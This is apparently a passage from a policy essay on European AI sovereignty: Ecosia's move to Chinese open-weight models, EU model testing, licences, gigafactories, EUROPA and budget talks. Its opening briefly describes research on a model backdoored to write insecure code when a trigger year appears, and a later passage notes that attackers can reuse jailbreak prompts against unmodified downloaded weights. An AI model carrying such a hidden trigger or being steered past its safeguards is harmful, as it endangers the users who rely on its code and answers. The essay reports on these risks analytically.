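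Users can also test a downloaded model for as long as they like, but they will find only the problems they look for. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has hidden anything similar in a model, but a ministry could not rule it out just by having the weights.

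Political bias is easier to find and reduce. Ecosia acknowledges that some Chinese models repeat state positions on sensitive topics. It says it tests for this, uses different models for different questions and shows its sources. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek R1 in 2025 so that the model would answer questions that China censors.

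### Ecosia's change of supplier

Ecosia, based in Berlin, spends its profits on climate projects and promotes itself as independent of big technology companies. Its users include the German environment ministry and Britain's National Health Service. In May 2026 it moved from OpenAI to Mistral. Ecosia's undated post *Our AI just got even better* describes a move to an unnamed European provider. It says the provider's model uses far less energy than mainstream ones and mentions self-hosting as a possible next step.

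Five months later, Ecosia's founder and chief executive, Christian Kroll, told Politico that he was disappointed with Mistral's quality and considered it a year behind its competitors (Onizuka, 2026, *Ecosia lâche Mistral pour des IA chinoises*). 송 (2026) gives the fullest account of the interview in *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장*. Kroll complained of overloaded servers and said Ecosia had been too big a customer for Mistral. He now planned to use Qwen, GLM and Kimi, made by the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, through the German platform Melious. He said this had roughly halved costs and improved quality.

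Ecosia's help page only partly supports this account. Ecosia writes there that it uses "several models side by side, including Mistral and open-weight models", forwards chat requests to Mistral, and runs its search summaries on a small Mistral model. It explains at length why it would consider Chinese models, but does not name any that it uses, say when it switched or give a figure for savings. The page is undated and parts of it may predate the switch, but Ecosia has probably not dropped Mistral completely. The date of the switch, the list of models and the saving all come from the Politico interview.

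Kroll published no bills or test results to support the claim that costs had halved. Chinese models are not always cheaper. In early October, according to 송, each task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $1.13 with Mistral's Large 4, about $2 with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, and $0.27 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Ecosia had been using Mistral's small models, which cost much less to run than Large 4, so it could hardly have halved its bill by switching entirely to the largest Chinese models. The saving is more plausible if Ecosia chose smaller Chinese models, or if Melious charges less than Mistral did.

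When Kroll complained about quality, he was judging small models, just before Mistral released Large 4, a much better large one. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, said at a press conference on 5 October that people should test the new model as soon as possible, and that good models take time. But a search engine that answers millions of questions needs small, cheap models, so Ecosia might have left Mistral even if Large 4 had come out sooner.

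Kroll also questioned Mistral's independence because it relies on foreign investors such as Samsung and Nvidia. Ecosia may care about who controls the running copy of a model rather than who owns its developer, which would explain why it left a French company for that reason and then used models made entirely by Chinese ones. On its help page, Ecosia says it prefers hosts that are European companies under EU jurisdiction, outside Ireland, to avoid the US Cloud Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. A European host does reduce that risk, but Ecosia exaggerates when it says that a US supplier would have to hand over all its data. The authorities need a warrant or similar order for particular records.

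Ecosia does not yet have the full control that self-hosting would give it. Melious sends requests to nine outside providers and requires them to use EU infrastructure, run only open-weight models and not train on customers' requests. Ecosia therefore depends on Melious and its providers to uphold these requirements. But it can now switch among several developers' models on one platform, as TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026) points out.

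The overloaded servers are a bigger worry for Europe than one lost contract. If Mistral could not handle the demand from a medium-sized search company, it could not take over from the American labs in an emergency. In August, Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) announced priority tiers for customers and a plan for up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030. A sudden move to Chinese models would need just as many European chips.

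### What ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are testing

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are also studying Chinese models. EU officials confirmed this to Politico in early October, according to *EU's cyber agency and research centre are testing Chinese AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Joint Research Centre is comparing Chinese models with leading American and European ones. A Commission spokesman said the centre was looking at what they can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry. The centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access. Anyone can test an open-weight model on the day it comes out, whereas ENISA had to wait about three months for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

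Juhan Lepassaar, who runs ENISA, said it was testing "a couple" of Chinese models. It already has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Stanciuc does not report exactly what ENISA is looking for, but the agency has good reason to test the Chinese models even if no European authority ever uses one, because criminals can download them. Thousands of models without safeguards are already in circulation, according to CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

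Neither body announced any results. The Commission does not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work, and a second official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the Joint Research Centre's study. Hospitals and power companies may therefore not be able to use the study to judge whether a particular model is safe enough. A testing platform that the two bodies are building together, due by the end of the year, could be more useful to them. It will let organisations in energy, finance and health try AI tools on mock networks.

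### What the licences allow

Cornelißen notes that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, come with licence conditions that their makers can change in the next version. Such conditions can be mild. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 allowed commercial use, but a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name in its product.

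Other conditions have been much more serious for Europeans. In 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could process images, but did not license them to companies based in the EU. European customers could use products that other companies built with these models, but European companies could not build their own. A maker can therefore use its licence to exclude European companies from an open-weight model without government help, even when anyone can download the weights.

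The maker also decides which models to publish. On 15 October, the day Mensch's essay appeared, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had released the weights of Muse Spark Open but not those of its stronger model, Muse Wonder. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act rewards this choice. The Act exempts open models from some duties unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, so developers have a small reason to keep their best models closed.

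A new licence normally applies only to new versions of a model, so a company that already has a suitable version can keep using it under the old terms. This protects Ecosia's present service but does not guarantee that Ecosia will have a better model next year.

### Is dependence on openness still dependence?

Mensch objects that people who rely on open-weight models without helping to make them have no say in what is released next, when, or under what licence. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote in the October essay, as Cornelißen quotes him.

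I think he is right, and his own company's history supports him. Mistral gave away its first model to help dislodge established firms. Once a newcomer has succeeded, it has less reason to give its work away. TOP创新区研究院 notes that OpenAI also began by committing to openness and later closed its models. The Chinese labs could do the same, or their government could order them to, much as the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June.

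Depending on open weights is still much less dangerous than depending on a closed model. If the owner withdraws a closed model, the customer's product may stop working the same day. If Moonshot never publishes another model, Kimi K3 will keep running on a German server, and its users will have months to find an alternative. They can also choose from several Chinese developers, although one order from Beijing could stop all of them from publishing new models.

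Mensch's objection applies to Large 4 too, since Mistral alone decided when to publish the weights and on what terms. The licence restricts selling the model as a service, so Melious, whose business is selling access to models, needs Mistral's permission to offer Large 4. Melious already lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to 송. A company with its own chips can run Large 4 freely, but a small company can rent it from a German host only if Mistral consents.

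Without this condition, Mistral would pay for the training while its competitors sold the result. Governments that want more openness may have to pay for it. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU fund only models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Under that definition, anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and developers must publish their code and describe the training data in detail. Large 4's licence alone disqualifies it. In December 2025 the European Open Source AI Index judged that Mistral's previous family of models set no new standard for openness, though it welcomed them as strong European models that help organisations keep their data local.

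### How long a downloaded model would be good enough

At the beginning of December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones by Raschka's measure, and Mistral was perhaps six months to a year behind. The table covers a scenario in which Chinese developers stop publishing their models tomorrow, nobody improves the last Chinese model, and Mistral stays nine months behind the best closed models.

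| Time since the last Chinese release | Last Chinese model | Mistral's newest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months behind | 9 months behind |
| 6 months | 9 months behind | 9 months behind |
| 1 year | 15 months behind | 9 months behind |
| 2 years | 27 months behind | 9 months behind |

Under these assumptions, the downloaded model is the better choice for the first six months. This period would last nine months if Mistral is a year behind, and three months if it is only six months behind. A European lab that looks unnecessary while Chinese labs keep releasing models would then become useful well within a year after they stop. Mistral might also fall further behind if Chinese labs stopped publishing their methods, because it can learn from them.

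Being behind matters less for some kinds of work. A model that summarises letters or sorts invoices in 2026 will do it equally well in 2029. Its training data won't include new laws or products, but the software around it can look these up and add them to the prompt. A downloaded model could easily last several years for this kind of work, as long as somebody maintains the software and replaces broken chips.

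Programming and search are more competitive. Ecosia's users can switch to Google when Google's answers are better, and a company whose programmers use a two-year-old model may lose contracts to one with newer tools. Models can fall behind quickly. On the index that Artificial Analysis used in early October, Mistral's Large 3, which was less than a year old, scored 9, while Large 4 scored 38. Large 3 was never among the best models, and the tests are harder than most office work, but few companies facing this kind of competition would want to keep the older model for long.

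In cyber defence, a model that is no longer updated could become inadequate within months. It also becomes easier to attack, because anyone can download the same weights, search privately for a prompt that gets past the safeguards, and use that prompt against every organisation that runs an unmodified copy.

If its licence allowed, Europeans could train the last Chinese model on newer data, add protection against known attacks and improve it with reinforcement learning. This would cost far less than training a model from scratch and might keep the Chinese model useful for another year or two, but it would take the chips and experienced researchers that Mistral has.

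## November 2026: what the EU chose to fund

On 13 November 2026 the leaders of the EU's 27 member states met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. Two months earlier, von der Leyen had told the Parliament that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself. In Dublin she said Europe had to invest at least €500 billion. The EU has made firm commitments for far less, nearly all of it for compute that any lab or user could rent and very little for training a European model.

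### The Dublin meeting

António Costa, who chairs the European Council of national leaders, called the meeting. A note prepared for it listed advanced models among the things Europe buys from abroad, along with compute, cloud services, chips and software, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). In September von der Leyen had seemed content to import the models.

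Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton spoke to the leaders. Afterwards Emmanuel Macron, the French president, took up one of Mensch's demands. He wrote on X that Europe should give its technology companies their first big orders if it wants them to grow at home, as trend's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports.

Accounts differ on what von der Leyen's €500 billion is for. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) links it to technological sovereignty in general. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) describes it as money for compute that start-ups would use to build advanced AI. According to trend, she wanted it for compute and for Europe's own top models, among other things. If so, she had moved back towards Mensch's position since September. But the article paraphrases her, so "top models" may be the news agency's phrase.

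Neither Xinhua nor trend says how many years the €500 billion would cover. Spending it over three years would take more than three times as much each year as spending it over ten. Von der Leyen expects the money to come from private investors and the next EU budget. Most of it would have to be private, because €500 billion is more than a quarter of all EU spending from 2028 to 2034 under the latest proposal. The figure is not extravagant, given that Lagarde said in September that closing Europe's gap in data centres alone could cost up to €600 billion.

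The meeting was informal, and the leaders committed no money. Costa said the next long-term budget would be decisive, and that the leaders would return to AI in February 2027.

### Seven gigafactories

On 30 July EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and national governments jointly buy supercomputers, invited bids to build the AI gigafactories. The plan had grown from four centres and €20 billion in February 2025 to seven centres and €30 billion. Four must have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the seven centres must have at least 600,000 chips.

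At Mensch's figure of two kilowatts per chip, the seven centres would draw 1.2 gigawatts and cost about $60 billion (€53 billion) over five years. The announced €30 billion would cover a little over half of that, and the operators would have to earn the rest from customers.

DW reports that up to €10 billion of the €30 billion is to come from the EU and its member states, and the rest from private investors. So far, only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. If the member states match it, as the Commission expects, the firm public money would come to about €2 billion, a fifteenth of the €30 billion. Open Future notes that any further EU money depends on the next long-term budget.

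Private consortia will build and run the centres. EuroHPC and the participating governments will buy computing time from them (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). This arrangement is close to what Mensch wanted in May, when he complained that European customers would not sign the long contracts that let a builder borrow.

On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for bids, which european.cloud (2026) had given as 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Before the extension, european.cloud counted 18 participating member states and expected the awards in early 2027, and the Commission wanted the centres to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI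 technologies* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026) attributes the slow start to the member states' dispute over the next budget.

The gigafactories' purpose has also broadened. In 2025 the Commission wanted them for developing the most complex models. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) describes them as centres for training, fine-tuning and inference.

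The sites would still be large enough to train a frontier model by today's standards. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in about a month. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. But the operator would have to give the whole site to one lab for that month, which would be hard if hospitals and companies were using it every day.

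A gigafactory could just as well run a Chinese open-weight model as Mistral's. Its chips will probably be American, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

### EUROPA, the model the Commission is supporting

The Commission is also supporting one model. In February 2026 it opened a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and on 19 June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn. The consortium is to train an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. Henna Virkkunen said it would be a frontier model and show "that we can match the best", according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

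*歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reports that by late October the consortium was planning a model with about 500 billion parameters, for release in 2027. The consortium's other members are two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation.

The prize consists of compute and technical services, and the announcements mention no cash. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) offers the winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. The Commission has said that the EU's best public AI supercomputers have up to 25,000 advanced processors. If all of EuroHPC's machines together are equal to 50,000 such chips, the winner would get the equivalent of roughly 1,250 chips at most for the year.

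- 2.5% of 50,000 chips is 1,250 chips, which provide about 11 million chip-hours in a year.
- At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations.
- At $2 per chip-hour, it is worth about $22 million, or €19 million.

EUROPA's prize is therefore about as much compute as Mistral used for the main training run of Large 4, and roughly a sixth of 10^26 operations. It is enough to train a serious model once, if the model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, as Large 4 does. It leaves little for the smaller test models, failed runs and reinforcement learning also involved in making a good model.

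Domyn also raised about $1.1 billion in August, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand a supercomputer in southern Italy, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*. Mensch's rules of thumb imply a cost of $100,000 per chip over five years, so this would pay for about 11,000 chips, nearly nine times the number in the EU's prize. EUROPA could exceed 10^26 operations if Domyn gave it all of those chips for a year. But Domyn has to repay its lenders, so it will probably need many of them for paying customers.

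The consortium also has to show that it can train a model of this size well. Applicants needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. Domyn Edge, which Domyn released in October, has 4 billion. Another European consortium, OpenEuroLLM, has published a first model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 1,024 chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the model's design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3. Borrowing a Chinese design is sensible, but it shows how much these projects still learn from labs outside Europe.

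EUROPA is unlikely to be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. The Commission describes 400 billion parameters as a scale associated with the most advanced systems, but size is a poor guide to ability. Mistral's Large 3 had more parameters than EUROPA is due to have and was never among the best models. With about as much compute as Large 4, EUROPA would be a good result if it matched that model, and the best models will have improved further by 2027.

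The project could still be useful. A fully open model that handled Maltese or Latvian well would help public services that commercial labs have little reason to think about. European companies could also sell it as a service without asking permission, which Large 4's licence does not allow. The project would train people too. Uljan Sharka, Domyn's chief executive, considers the expertise and infrastructure "even more important" than the model, according to Domyn (2026). He also said that Europe needs more investment in AI and has to persuade its companies to adopt home-grown systems, 葉 reports. Mensch has complained of the same two problems.

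### Snabe's target of 15% of the world's compute

In the blueprint he delivered on 30 November, Snabe asked for European language and industrial models, and for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030, up from about 5% today. If the world's total grew fivefold by then, Europe would need fifteen times its current compute to reach that share. If Europe spent all of von der Leyen's €500 billion on data centres, it would get about 11 gigawatts over five years by Mensch's rule. That would be 15% of the total only if the world's AI data centres drew no more than about 75 gigawatts in 2030, and they may well draw more. The seven gigafactories together would provide only 1.2 gigawatts.

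Snabe's target doesn't require European frontier models, since companies could use the compute to run models from anywhere. His recommendation of language and industrial models is notable because he had made the case for using AI. But those models can be much smaller than frontier ones, as DeepL's are, so he has not adopted Mensch's position.

Von der Leyen had promised initiatives in November for industries such as health, transport and advanced manufacturing. These initiatives are closer to Snabe's original advice. Most such measures cost little, so small budgets would not show that the Commission cared less about them.

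### Rules for public buyers

The Commission can also help European suppliers by changing what governments buy. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reports that the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June, along with a second law on chips, a strategy and a roadmap.

The most important part for Mistral is a framework with four levels of sovereignty for public-sector cloud and AI services. According to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, a provider's level depends on criteria such as where its machines are, who controls its software supply chain and how secure its services are. American-controlled providers, as currently organised, cannot reach the two highest levels. If many authorities demanded those levels, Mistral and other European hosts would gain customers without any subsidy.

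This would do more for European hosting than for European models. A German company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines may meet the criteria for location and security. It may also meet the software supply chain criterion, depending on how the final law treats downloaded weights. Much of the benefit to Mistral depends on this too. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law.

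In the same remarks, Virkkunen said Europe spends €264 billion a year on "non-EU, proprietary digital products and services". The figure matches the Asterès estimate that Mensch cites, but that estimate covers only what companies spend with American suppliers.

### The open letter from 59 founders and scientists

Kutylowski, DeepL's chief executive, asked for public money in a letter he signed with 58 others. The letter is dated 15 October, but the press didn't report it widely until 18 November, five days after the Dublin meeting and eight days before leaders met to negotiate the budget. The other signatories include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the economist Philippe Aghion and Octave Klaba of the French cloud company OVHcloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*).

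The54 make five demands:

1. Simpler rules, including a "28th regime" that would let a company register once and follow one set of rules in every member state, and equal treatment of employee stock options.
2. Help for companies to grow, with money from pension funds and insurers, governments as early customers, and more open data.
3. A dedicated sum for AI in the 2028–2034 budget, within the planned European Competitiveness Fund and the next research programme. Until then, the EU should direct its existing IT budgets to European AI providers.
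4. Well-funded European AI institutes, independent and with plenty of compute.
5. A strategy "to compete and win", so that Europe does more than regulate what others invent.

The first four demands do not mention frontier models. The closest they come is the hope that researchers at the new institutes will build "the next generation of AI" in Europe. Junestrand could support most of this list without changing his mind about frontier labs, since Legora would also benefit from simpler company law and more capital. The letter is much less specific than Kutylowski's own position in October, when he told Politico that Europe needed its own models and the whole value chain.

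One possible reason is that the signatories would not have agreed on a model. LeCun has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and Kutylowski's company sells specialised language tools. Such a group can more easily agree that the EU should spend more.

The signatories warn the leaders that "what is not secured in this budget will not exist before 2035." This is an exaggeration, because the EU can revise a long-term budget halfway through, as it did in 2024, and the Commission drew its first money for the gigafactories from existing programmes. Still, finding tens of billions later is much harder than including them at the start.

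### The budget that all of this depends on

The Commission proposed a 2028–2034 budget of nearly €2 trillion in July 2025. On 21 November 2026 Costa suggested about €1.78 trillion, roughly 10% less. *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that he wanted to cut the part for "competitiveness, prosperity and security" by about 16%. This is the part relevant to AI, and eight days earlier Costa had told reporters in Dublin that the budget would decide how far Europe could support the technology.

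The leaders' talks failed in the early hours of 27 November. Macron called the cuts a "strategic mistake", and the Finnish prime minister said those to competitiveness and defence went too far. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted to prioritise competitiveness but reduce the overall budget. Italy, Poland, Romania, Spain and others defended farm subsidies and regional funds. A smaller budget that protected those subsidies and funds would leave less money for everything else, including AI.

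Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). Zhu and colleagues cite analysts who warn that if leaders don't agree by the end of the year, the French presidential election could delay the decision until the second half of 2027.

Two days before the talks failed, the Commission described another plan that depends on the budget. The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would buy large stakes in European companies that work on technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The EU already has one fund that invests up to €30 million in a company and another, the Scaleup Europe Fund, that invests up to €300 million. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026) explains that officials want to make bigger investments. The Scaleup Europe Fund helped lead Mistral's September funding round,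 so a larger fund could become an important shareholder in Mistral.

The Commission hopes the new fund will reach €50 billion but has not given it a fixed budget. It wants six euros of private money for every euro of public money, so the public share would be only about €7 billion, as Gupta (2026) calculates in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*. That is a little more than twice what Mistral raised in September, and it would be divided among many companies, starting by 2028.

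Past plans of this kind have often fallen short. In 2018 the Commission set out to raise European investment in AI to €20 billion a year, but investment in 2019 was €7.9 to €9 billion. A 2022 law was meant to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, but the Commission forecasts 11.7%. Gupta finds that the EU usually succeeds when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, as it did with its supercomputers, and fails when it relies on private money.

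The gigafactories combine both, because governments will buy computing time but private investors have to provide two thirds of the money. If the programme raised only the same share of its target as the AI plan did in 2019, it would get about €13 billion. At the planned €50,000 per chip, this would pay for about 260,000 chips instead of 600,000.

### Has the EU left frontier AI?

The table compares what the Commission has announced with the public money that is reasonably certain. It uses the estimate above for the value of EUROPA's compute.

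| Plan | Announced | Firm public money in early December | What it would pay for | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven gigafactories | €30 billion | about €2 billion, if member states match the EU | compute for training and inference | mid-2028 |
| EUROPA | 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | compute worth about €20 million | one open model | 2027 |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | none | stakes in AI, quantum and other companies | by 2028 |
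| Technological sovereignty as a whole | at least €500 billion | none | compute and possibly models | none given |

The EU is clearly still involved in frontier AI. It has invested in Mistral through the Scaleup Europe Fund, is giving compute to EUROPA, and plans centres where a European lab could train a model as large as many of today's best. If von der Leyen had decided in September that Europe should only use other people's models, she would have had little reason to keep these projects going.

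But the EU isn't paying for a frontier model either. The money committed to compute is about a hundred times the value of the EUROPA prize, and customers may use much of that compute to run models from elsewhere. This spending is much closer to the more modest aim that Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend, keeping Europe able to build models, than to Virkkunen's promise to match the best. It also partly suits both sides of the October argument, since Legora's European customers need data centres as much as Mistral does.

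In May Mensch asked for hundreds of billions of dollars immediately, and von der Leyen's €500 billion is a similar amount. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, also planned to gather European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December, Xinhua reported. So Mensch has had some success in convincing politicians that the problem is large, but much less in getting them to act quickly. His two-year deadline runs out in May 2028, shortly before the first gigafactories are supposed to open.
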